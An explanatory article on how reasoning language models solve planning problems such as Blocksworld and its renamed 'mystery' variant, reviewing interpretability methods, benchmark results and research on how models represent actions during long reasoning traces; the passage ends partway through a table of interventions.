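# How Reasoning Models Choose Actions and Check Preconditions in Planning Problems

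## Planning problems, reasoning models and the tools for looking inside them

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers have written planning programs since the middle of the twentieth century, and anyone who reads such a program's code can see how it picks each action. Large language models now solve planning problems too, by writing the plan out as text. Reading their code reveals very little about how they pick actions, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Among these models, reasoning models tend to do best on planning puzzles. Developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer.

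At each step of a plan, the model must choose an action that is legal in the current state. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, have partly explained how models do this. Most of their evidence comes from small models, models fine-tuned on a single kind of puzzle, or mathematical constructions. Nobody appears to have published a complete description of the computations a general reasoning model uses to solve a planning problem.

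### The parts of a planning problem

The usual way to write down a planning problem goes back to *STRIPS* (1970), in which Nilsson and Fikes described a robot problem solver at the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem has objects, such as blocks, and predicates, which are true or false statements about objects, such as "block A is clear". A fact is a predicate that is true, and the state is the set of all current facts. The problem also specifies an initial state, a goal (some facts that must hold at the end) and a list of actions.

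Each action *a* comes with three sets of predicates. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all be true before anyone may take the action. Its effects are the predicates it makes true, add(*a*), and the predicates it makes false, del(*a*). An action is valid in state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, when every precondition is among the current facts. Taking it produces a new state:

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

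Applying an action removes the facts it deletes from the current state and puts in the facts it adds. A plan solves the problem if each action is valid when its turn comes and the final state contains every goal fact. Under this definition, a valid action does not have to be useful.

Nilsson and Fikes's formula lists only the facts that an action changes and assumes that all others stay true. Some earlier systems needed an explicit rule for everything an action left alone, so after a robot moved, the program had to prove that each box was still in its place. A language model that writes a plan also has to keep track of which facts still hold. A fact from the first line of the prompt may still be true five actions later, even though no text in between has repeated it.

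### Blocksworld with three blocks

Blocksworld is the standard small example of a planning problem. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. The domain file *4 Op-blocks world* gives the complete rules in a planning language derived from STRIPS.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up *x* | *x* is clear; *x* is on the table; hand empty | holding *x* | all three preconditions |
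| put down *x* | holding *x* | *x* is clear; *x* is on the table; hand empty | the precondition |
| stack *x* on *y* | holding *x*; *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand empty | both preconditions |
| unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand empty | holding *x*; *y* is clear | all three preconditions |

A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it. As the last column shows, this domain is unusual in that every action makes all of its own preconditions false. The hand therefore alternates between empty and full with each action, so knowing only whether it is empty rules out half of the action types. A model could use that pattern to avoid many illegal moves while tracking very little of the state.

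A useful worked problem comes from a sample prompt in the appendix to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* by Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026). Blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on A, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on C and B on A. With three blocks there are 16 possible predicates: six of the form "*x* is on *y*", three each for "on the table", "clear" and "holding", and one for the empty hand. Six of the 16 are true at the start:

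- A is on the table
- B is on the table
- C is on A
- B is clear
- C is clear
- the hand is empty

If no block can be stacked on itself, there are 18 possible actions: three pick-ups, three put-downs, six ways to stack and six ways to unstack. Only picking up B and unstacking C from A are valid. The hand is empty, which rules out all nine put-down and stack actions. Picking up A fails because C is on top of it, and picking up C fails because C isn't on the table. The other five unstack actions fail because the first block named isn't on the second.

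Unstacking C from A and picking up B are both legal, but only unstacking C makes progress. The goal requires B to end up on A, but A has to move onto C first, and it can't move while C is on top of it. After unstacking C, reaching the goal takes five more actions. After picking up B, it takes at least seven, and the quickest way is to put B back down and start again. The full plan follows.

| Step | Action | Facts afterwards | Valid next actions |
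|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A, B on table; C on A; B, C clear; hand empty | pick up B; unstack C from A |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B on table; A, B clear; holding C | put down C; stack C on A; stack C on B |
| 2 | put down C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty | pick up A; pick up B; pick up C |
| 3 | pick up A | B, C on table; B, C clear; holding A | put down A; stack A on B; stack A on C |
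| 4 | stack A on C | B, C on table; A on C; A, B clear; hand empty | pick up B; unstack A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | C on table; A on C; A clear; holding B | put down B; stack B on A |
| 6 | stack B on A | C on table; A on C; B on A; B clear; hand empty | (goal reached) |

The shortest plan has six steps, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Picking up B has the same three preconditions every time, and they hold at the start, after step 2 and after step 4, but it is the right action only after step 4.

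There are two separate questions about what happens inside a model: which actions are valid now, and which valid action should come next (action selection). Nilsson and Fikes built the same separation into their program. One procedure tested which actions applied in a single state and whether the goal held there, while another searched across states for a plan. They separated these tasks because an earlier system that mixed them had been very slow.

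Selecting an action can also be far harder than checking whether it is valid. In Blocksworld, checking validity means looking up at most three facts per action. Bylander showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Finding a solution in Blocksworld is much easier because, as Bylander points out, one can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is still hard. Other researchers had already proved that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

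That recipe makes experiments harder to interpret, because it produces exactly the six-step plan above for the three-block problem. A model that solves this problem may have looked several moves ahead or may simply have taken everything apart and rebuilt it. In other problems, the two approaches lead to different plans. In an example from *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-4 solved a four-block problem by taking down two stacks when only one was in the way, using six actions where four would do. The benchmark still scored the answer as a success, because its basic test accepts any valid plan that reaches the goal.

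### The same puzzle under other names

A model trained on a lot of text about picking things up and putting them down may solve Blocksworld problems by association. To test for this, Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and predicates with unrelated words.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up *x* | attack *x* |
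| put down *x* | succumb *x* |
| stack *x* on *y* | overcome *x* from *y* |
| unstack *x* from *y* | feast *x* from *y* |
| *x* is clear | province *x* |
| *x* is on the table | planet *x* |
| hand empty | harmony |
| holding *x* | pain *x* |
| *x* is on *y* | *x* craves *y* |

The appendix by Kharlapenko and colleagues lists the names "craves" under "holding" and "pain" under "on". These column headings seem to be swapped, since in the prompt itself "craves" relates two objects and attacking an object makes "pain" true of it.

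In this vocabulary, the three-block problem starts with C craving A, A and B both "planet", B and C both "province", and harmony true. The goal is that A craves C and B craves A. The solution is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from C, attack B and overcome B from A. A conventional planning program would treat the two versions as the same problem, but language models' accuracy drops steeply under the new names.

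The prompts differ slightly in format as well as vocabulary. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences and leaves the model to infer some effects, such as A becoming clear once C is removed from it. The mystery prompt states the preconditions and effects of each action. If anything, this should make the mystery prompt easier to follow, so the difference in format is unlikely to explain the drop.

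Renaming also helps researchers look inside a model. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 14 more sets of names, including one in which "illuminate" means pick up. If a model's internal activity for "attack" in one version comes to resemble its activity for "illuminate" in another, the resemblance is unlikely to come from the words' everyday meanings.

### How a transformer produces the next action

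Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "attack" may enter the model as "att" and "ack". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so information from lower layers can persist while higher layers build on it.

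A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*ᵢ from its hidden state, and for each earlier position *j* (and for *i* itself) a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector *v*ⱼ. It then compares the query with every key:

weightᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors and writes the result into the hidden state at position *i*. The query and keys determine which positions the head copies information from, and the value vectors contain that information. For example, a head's query at the end of "unstack C" could match the keys of earlier text about what is on top of C, but whether a trained model contains such a head would have to be tested.

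The other components, feed-forward blocks, process each token's hidden state separately. They can combine the information that attention has gathered there, so three signals for "C is on A", "C is clear" and "the hand is empty" might become one signal for "valid". After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to give every possible next token a probability, then emits one of them.

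A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces one token. Because the number of layers is fixed and the model can't loop within a pass, it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, however difficult the problem. It can also run many computations in parallel, so several attention heads could in principle test several candidate actions at once.

Writing tokens gives the model a loop, because each token it emits goes back in at the bottom layer, where every later pass can use it. Suppose the model has just written "unstack C from A". If it then writes "now A is clear", later passes can retrieve that fact directly from the text. Otherwise, the network has to derive the fact again from the earlier words or reuse hidden states from earlier tokens. Attention allows this reuse only in higher layers. What layer 30 computed for an earlier token can reach layer 31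 and above for a later token, but not layer 5, so a result computed in a high layer can return to the bottom only as text. Traces on Mystery Blocksworld commonly run to 15,000 tokens or more, with one forward pass per token.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to write Blocksworld plans. One version learned from sequences with a goal, an initial state and then only actions. The other learned from sequences that also gave the full state after every action. The second version can read the current facts in the text, but the first has no written record of the intermediate states, so any tracking of them has to happen in its hidden states.

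### Reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It can do very little computing of its own, so if it succeeds, the hidden state must already hold the information in a simple form.

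To test whether Gemma's hidden states encode validity, Emami and colleagues stopped each of the model's plans at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. They appended each candidate to the partial plan, averaged the hidden states over the candidate's tokens, and trained one probe per layer on 80 per cent of the data, keeping the rest for testing. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of actions labelled valid that are valid) and recall (the share of valid actions that are labelled valid). Accuracy would be misleading because 16 of the 18 actions in the three-block problem are invalid, so a probe that labelled every action invalid would be right 89 per cent of the time but have an F1 of zero.

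A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Emami and colleagues say they did not test for a causal link, and their results give reason for caution. In models fine-tuned on near-optimal Blocksworld plans, probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, yet the same models gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one in only 9 per cent of test plans. Probe scores for different predicates are also hard to compare, because a predicate that is true about half the time gives a probe more balanced examples than one that is nearly always false.

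The logit lens is another way to read a hidden state, and it needs no training. Researchers take the state from a middle layer and apply the step that normally follows the last layer, which shows what token the model would favour if it stopped there. For instance, it could show that "pick" is the top token before layer 25 and "unstack" is the top token from then on. The method can only reveal information that a vocabulary token expresses, and a middle layer may store information in a form that the final step doesn't decode. The lack of a sensible word is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent. Even when a sensible word appears, the finding is a correlation.

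### Changing hidden states

Showing that a model uses some information takes an intervention. Steering adds a chosen vector to hidden states while the model runs. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. They averaged the model's hidden states for each action and predicate late in successful traces, and subtracted the average over all actions (or all predicates) to isolate what was particular to each. They then mixed the resulting vectors into the hidden states for the same words early in new traces:

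*h′* = *s* · *h* + (1 − *s*) · *v*

Here *h* is the original hidden state and *v* is the late-trace vector. They set *s* to two thirds, then rescaled *h′* to the length of *h* so that any effect would come from the direction of the change. If accuracy rises, the added vectors caused the increase.

Why the vectors helped is less clear. In the early layers, random vectors of the same size also raised accuracy, perhaps by blurring the misleading everyday meanings of the words. At layer 20, random vectors no longer helped, while the late-trace vectors raised accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. A stricter control, tested in a smaller run, gave each action a different action's vector. These mismatched vectors lowered accuracy in the middle layers, but from about layer 30 upward they helped roughly as much as the correct ones. A gain from steering in those later layers is therefore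 poor evidence that the model was using the meaning of the particular action.

Patching replaces a hidden state, or the output of one component, with a value from elsewhere. In the classic design, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one fact, such as the three-block problem and the same problem with C on the table, where picking up A is valid. They then copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the output switches from unstacking C to picking up A, the copied activation carries enough information to change the choice in that setting. It may also carry other information, so patching a whole hidden state shows where the relevant information is more reliably than it shows what that information is.

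Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states for action and predicate words with averages across many namings, over 2,000 tokens. QwQ-32B kept a reasonable accuracy even when they replaced every action with the same vector. Reasonable accuracy after a replacement therefore proved little, so they relied on comparing correctly matched vectors with shuffled ones. The matched vectors did better.

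Ablation removes part of a model's computation by setting a component's output to zero, replacing it with an average or subtracting a direction from the hidden states. If performance falls, the model may have needed what was removed, or the intervention may have pushed the network into a state that didn't occur in training. To help separate these explanations, Kharlapenko and colleagues again used shuffled vectors as a comparison when they subtracted the late-trace directions. Subtracting the correct directions lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting the shuffled ones, with an error margin of about one point. If performance doesn't fall, that doesn't prove the component is unused, because another one may do the same job or take it over.

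A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation, such as testing whether a block is clear. None of these experiments alone is enough to establish that a circuit exists. Researchers usually combine ablations, which show that the components are necessary, with patches that trace information from one component to the next. Theorists can also prove that some setting of a transformer's weights would perform a given search. Such a proof shows that the architecture allows the computation, but not that training ever arrives at those weights.

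## What reasoning models write when they plan, and how often they succeed

Before it answers a Mystery Blocksworld problem, a reasoning model may write more text than there is in a long magazine article. Kharlapenko and colleagues read such traces by QwQ-32B and by DeepSeek's reasoning models, and found that the work tends to follow the same order:

1. The model compares the initial state with the goal and picks out the predicates that conflict.
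2. It alternates between working backwards from the goal, to find which actions it will need, and trying actions out to see which states they lead to.
3. It joins actions into a plan, checks that they are valid, and rebuilds the plan when it runs into a conflict.
4. It goes over the finished plan once more before answering.

In the three-block problem, for example, working backwards from "A craves C" leads to the action "overcome A from C", which requires "pain A". Only "attack A" or a "feast" action on A can make that true. Attacking A requires "province A", which is false at the start because C craves A, so the model has to deal with C first.

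The first two activities fill roughly the first half of a trace. QwQ-32B typically moves from examining single actions to building chains of them at around 7,000 tokens, about when its hidden states for the action words settle. This account of the order comes from reading traces by hand, without counting how often a trace departed from it. It also doesn't establish whether the written steps determine which actions the model chooses.

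Reasoning models can plan with almost no trial and error when a problem uses familiar names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a trace from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on plain Blocksworld. The model finds the first goal block, lists the seven blocks on top of it, does the same for the second goal block, writes out the steps and checks them. However, Google's interface shows only a summary of the trace, which may omit some trial and error.

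### Accuracy on four-block problems

Kharlapenko and colleagues gave several models the same 300 four-block problems in the plain vocabulary and in the original mystery vocabulary.

| Model | Plain: accuracy | Plain: average tokens | Mystery: accuracy | Mystery: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 96% | 3,633 | 35% | 16,186 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 81% | 2,387 | 8% | 8,500 |
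| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 66% | 2,674 | 10% | 10,636 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 556 | 18% | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 353 | 0% | 1,479 |

A long trace doesn't guarantee a correct plan. QwQ-32B wrote more than four times as much when the problems used the mystery names, but its accuracy fell by almost two thirds. On the mystery problems, the two DeepSeek models in the table wrote at least twice as much as GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, and solved about half as many. The experimenters cut every trace off at 24,576 tokens, so QwQ-32B may have failed some problems because it reached that limit.

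The choice of replacement words matters a great deal. Across the 15 main namings, excluding one set of random strings, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 per cent to 47 or 48 per cent (the paper's text and detailed results differ by a point). The worst set used gardening words, naming the four actions "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". One of the best sets was "illuminate", "silence", "distill" and "divest". Kharlapenko and colleagues think that related words are harder to detach from their usual meanings. The gardening result fits that explanation, but a set of cooking terms scored 27 per cent, slightly above the average of 25 per cent for those 14 namings.

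QwQ-32B scored 65 per cent on the random strings, with traces of only about 2,000 tokens, because it recognised the problem as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. It had probably seen something similar in training. It scored 29 per cent on made-up but pronounceable words such as "flixate" and "grample", so meaningless names don't make the puzzle easy unless the model recognises it.

### Larger problems and newer models

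Language models are known as poor planners largely because of tests on small problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better on them in 2024 than its predecessors had, but still wasn't reliable.

Newer models can solve far bigger problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, to the test. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a widely used planning program, and two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes per problem.

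| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The planning programs also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

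Gemini's traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, because with the new names Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer problems in the recognised domains and seven fewer in the others. But random strings may be easier to handle than real words with misleading meanings, which gave QwQ-32B much more trouble and which Corrêa and colleagues didn't test.

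Smaller models remain well behind, and extra reasoning improves some of their planning skills more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, did better on questions about which actions are valid, what an action changes and whether a plan works. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much on questions about which facts or actions are reachable, or which facts every plan must make true at some point. Huang and colleagues conclude that planning draws on two separate abilities, but a statistical model that assumed two abilities predicted held-out answers only slightly better than one that assumed a single ability (86.1 against 84.7 per cent correct).

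### Three ways for a plan to fail

A validator is a program that replays a plan one action at a time and rejects it if any action is invalid or the plan doesn't reach the goal. A plan that passes may still be longer than necessary.

An example of an invalid action comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes a seven-disk answer by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning trace. The benchmark's annotation puts the first error at move 23, where disk 5 is moved onto a peg that holds disk 3. (The annotation can't be exactly right, because disk 5 would already be on that peg after 22 moves of the standard solution, but the move is illegal either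 way.) The answer continues to move 63 and ends with a claim that the puzzle is solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

Plans can also miss the goal without breaking a rule. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns trying to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without finishing. Other plans stop too soon. In a test by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 16-action plan for a Blocksworld problem that needs 1,614 actions.

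Bohnet and colleagues were mainly interested in needlessly long plans. They built Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. In most of them, each goal block sits in a different tower and the solver has to stack the goal blocks into a new one. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has this many actions:

*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1), summing over every *b* in *T*

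Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does putting each goal block in place, except the bottom one. If one goal block is under seven other blocks and a second is under three, the total is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. The last group of problems in the table below has two goal blocks in each tower and needs a different formula.

| What grows from problem to problem | Valid plans by Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest possible |
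|---|---|---|
| Tower height, number of towers and goal blocks together | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| Tower height only | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

Overall, the model produced a valid plan for about a third of the problems. The near-perfect optimality claimed in the abstract applies only to those valid plans, and only in the first two groups. The text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for the last two groups, which doesn't match the detailed results.

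Gemini 3 Pro's plans were shortest on problems where the best strategy is simply to clear all the goal blocks and then stack them. When each tower contains two goal blocks, a good plan sometimes moves a block straight to its final place while clearing the tower, but the model mostly missed these shortcuts. With 12 towers, it used 182 actions when 152 were enough, though LAMA used 260. The study gave LAMA only 60 seconds per problem, so this comparison with planning programs is much less demanding than the one by Corrêa and colleagues.

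### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A validator can also record where a plan first goes wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used this method to argue that reasoning models have a basic weakness. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, that happened at around eight disks, which require 255 moves, and the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 or 50.

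Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before correct ones, and on the hardest puzzles it found no correct solutions. In one puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In one trace, the model sent two actors across and left both agents behind. This move is legal, but Shojaee and colleagues mark the passage as the model wrongly reporting a broken rule. A validator would never catch this kind of error in a final plan.

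The collapse doesn't fit a constant error rate per move, even though a longer plan offers more chances for error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, its error rate was below 0.2 per cent per move, and at that rate it should have completed about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. It also made its first error earlier with twelve disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

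Lawsen and colleagues, whose reply Dellibarda Varela and colleagues summarise, criticised the experiments, arguing that the longest answers reached the models' output limits. Some of the River Crossing problems also had no solution, because the original study used more than five pairs, the most that can cross with a three-person boat.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger River Crossing problems and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They added that the first errors in the Tower of Hanoi came long before the models reached any output limit. Giving the models the solution method as pseudocode hadn't helped, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This inference is fairly convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode specifies every move. For Checker Jumping, another of the four puzzles,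 the pseudocode describes only a general trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution itself.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing problems, the model had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, so the early failures don't generalize to all reasoning models. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, which made output length much less of a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The critics were right about River Crossing, but output limits don't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results.

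Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote shorter traces as puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even with plenty of their token budget left. In Blocksworld, by contrast, Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's successful traces grew by about 47 tokens for each additional step in the shortest possible plan, while its failures clustered among the longest traces. Its longest valid plan had 1,122 steps, for a problem that could be solved in 860.

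## How a model represents the meaning of actions and predicates

In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block from the table. QwQ-32B learned a very different meaning for the word in training, so it has to connect the word with the rules in the prompt to work out whether it may attack block A. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for that connection in the model's hidden states for action and predicate words. They found that the hidden states of words with the same function become similar over the course of a trace, whatever the words normally mean. They call these "fluid reasoning representations", after the human ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

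The approach comes from *ICLR* (2025) by Park, Lee and colleagues, which examined how context changes a model's representations of words. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid, then gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, a long list of words produced by stepping at random from neighbour to neighbour. Nothing in the prompt described the grid. As the list grew, the average hidden states for the words rearranged themselves until a two-dimensional plot of them resembled it. To measure this, Park and colleagues calculated

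*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², summing over all pairs of words *i* and *j*

where *h*ᵢ is the average hidden state for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid neighbour. Old meanings didn't disappear, though. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the calendar order still dominated the hidden states and the new order appeared only in weaker directions.

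### Extracting a vector for each action

Kharlapenko and colleagues applied this method to planning traces. Suppose they want a vector for picking up, in the set of names (or naming) *N* that calls it "attack". They choose a layer and a position in the trace, then find every mention of "attack" in the 100 tokens before that position, across a batch of traces. (The appendix gives 200 tokens.) Each mention includes the pieces of the word and the one token before it. They average the hidden states within each mention, then average over the set *S* of all mentions:

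*r*(*a*, *N*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₘ (1/|*m*|) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ, for every mention *m* in *S* and every token *i* in *m*

Subtracting the average over the set *A* of all four actions then gives an "in-naming" vector:

*r̃*(*a*, *N*) = *r*(*a*, *N*) − (1/|*A*|) Σ_b *r*(*b*, *N*), for every action *b* in *A*

The in-naming vector for "attack" may still contain traces of violence, and the one for "illuminate" traces of light. Averaging over all the namings should cancel these out and leave what the words share, which is their function in the puzzle. The result is a "cross-naming" vector:

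*r̄*(*a*) = the average of *r̃*(*a*, *N*) over all namings *N*

The researchers repeated the procedure every 200 tokens and at every layer, and did the same for the five predicates. They left out the random-string naming, which QwQ-32B had recognised.

The vector for "attack" averages mentions from many different puzzles, including both "attack A" and "attack B", so it can't record whether attacking A is legal at a given moment. At most it can record what attacking is in general, perhaps including what it requires. To check a precondition, the model would have to combine that information with current facts about block A. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore describe vectors that a mechanism for checking or choosing actions could use, but they don't identify that mechanism or any attention head that uses the vectors.

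### How the vectors change during a trace

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. They worked mainly at layer 40 and got much the same results at layer 30.

Vectors for the original mystery names were taken at four points in the trace and compared with vectors from the other namings. When the original vectors came from 4,000 tokens or later, their similarity to vectors for the same action in other namings increased substantially as the other traces went on, then levelled off near 7,000 tokens. Vectors taken at 2,000 tokens showed no comparable increase, presumably because "attack" had not yet acquired much of its new meaning. The levelling off typically coincides with the model's move from single actions to chains of actions.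 This timing fits the idea that the model needs settled meanings before it can plan, but building chains could equally be what settles the meanings.

The change also depends on the layer. In plots of vectors taken at 7,000 tokens, the words for each action form clear clusters at layer 40. For example, "attack" is close to "illuminate" and the other words for picking up. The clusters separate at around layers 20 to 30. The vectors for stacking and unstacking are closer to each other than to those for picking up and putting down, perhaps because both actions involve two blocks.

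The paper also reports that, as a trace goes on, each action's vector becomes less similar to the cross-naming vectors for the other actions, until the similarity turns negative. The negative values are mostly a consequence of the method, which weakens Kharlapenko and colleagues' interpretation that the model is actively differentiating between actions. The subtraction makes the four cross-naming vectors sum to zero. If they have roughly equal lengths, a vector with a similarity of 0.75 to its own action's cross-naming vector must have an average similarity of about −0.25 to the other three.

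Comparing a naming's vector with the average across namings also overstates the agreement somewhat, because the average includes that naming. Even if 14 namings had completely unrelated vectors of equal length, each would have a similarity of about 0.27 to their average. Comparing the namings directly with each other avoids this problem and still shows the increase.

The vector for a familiar action name like "pick up" also changes during ordinary Blocksworld traces. It starts with a similarity of almost zero to the vectors for the same action in the mystery version, then becomes much more similar as the trace continues. The model therefore seems to build a representation of the action as it writes in both versions of the puzzle, rather than just translating "attack" into its existing representation of "pick up".

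That representation might encode the action's preconditions and effects, or something simpler, such as which actions usually come before and after it. In Blocksworld, for example, putting a block down often follows unstacking one, whatever the actions are called. Park and colleagues' experiment shows that such patterns can be enough to reshape hidden states, because the order of the words was the only evidence of the grid. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test whether their vectors contain particular preconditions.

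### The same change in models that can't solve the puzzle

Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran QwQ-32B's traces through Qwen2.5-32B, its base model before reasoning training. The base model's vectors changed in nearly the same way, only a little more slowly, but it solved none of the mystery problems when it had to write its own answers. They conclude that language models in general can adapt their representations to context, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for the adaptation to happen.

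This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same convergence appears in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which rarely solved the original mystery problems even though its average trace was long enough for the vectors to settle. It also appears in Nvidia's Llama Nemotron and in two versions of ByteDance's Seed-OSS, one of them a base model. A model can evidently write a long trace, develop similar vectors and still fail. The paper doesn't compare successful and failed traces by the same model, which would show whether convergence predicts success.

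Research on backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, also fits this pattern. Ward and colleagues (2025) found that a direction linked to backtracking already exists in the base model's hidden states but doesn't cause backtracking there. Training in reasoning apparently taught the model to use a representation it already had.

### Testing whether the model uses the vectors

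Kharlapenko and colleagues intervened on QwQ-32B's hidden states in three ways to test whether the similar vectors affect its answers or are merely a by-product of reading a long text.

| Intervention | Change to action and predicate words | Tokens affected | Layers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive steering | mix in vectors from 7,000 tokens | 1,500 to 2,500 | one at a time, from 1 to 60 | random vectors |
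| Symbolic patching | replace hidden states with cross-naming vectors | 2,000 to 4,000 | all up to a chosen layer | shuffled vectors |
| Negative steering | subtract in-naming vectors from 4,000 tokens | 2,000 to 4,000 | 10 to 20, or 10 to 30 | shuffled vectors |

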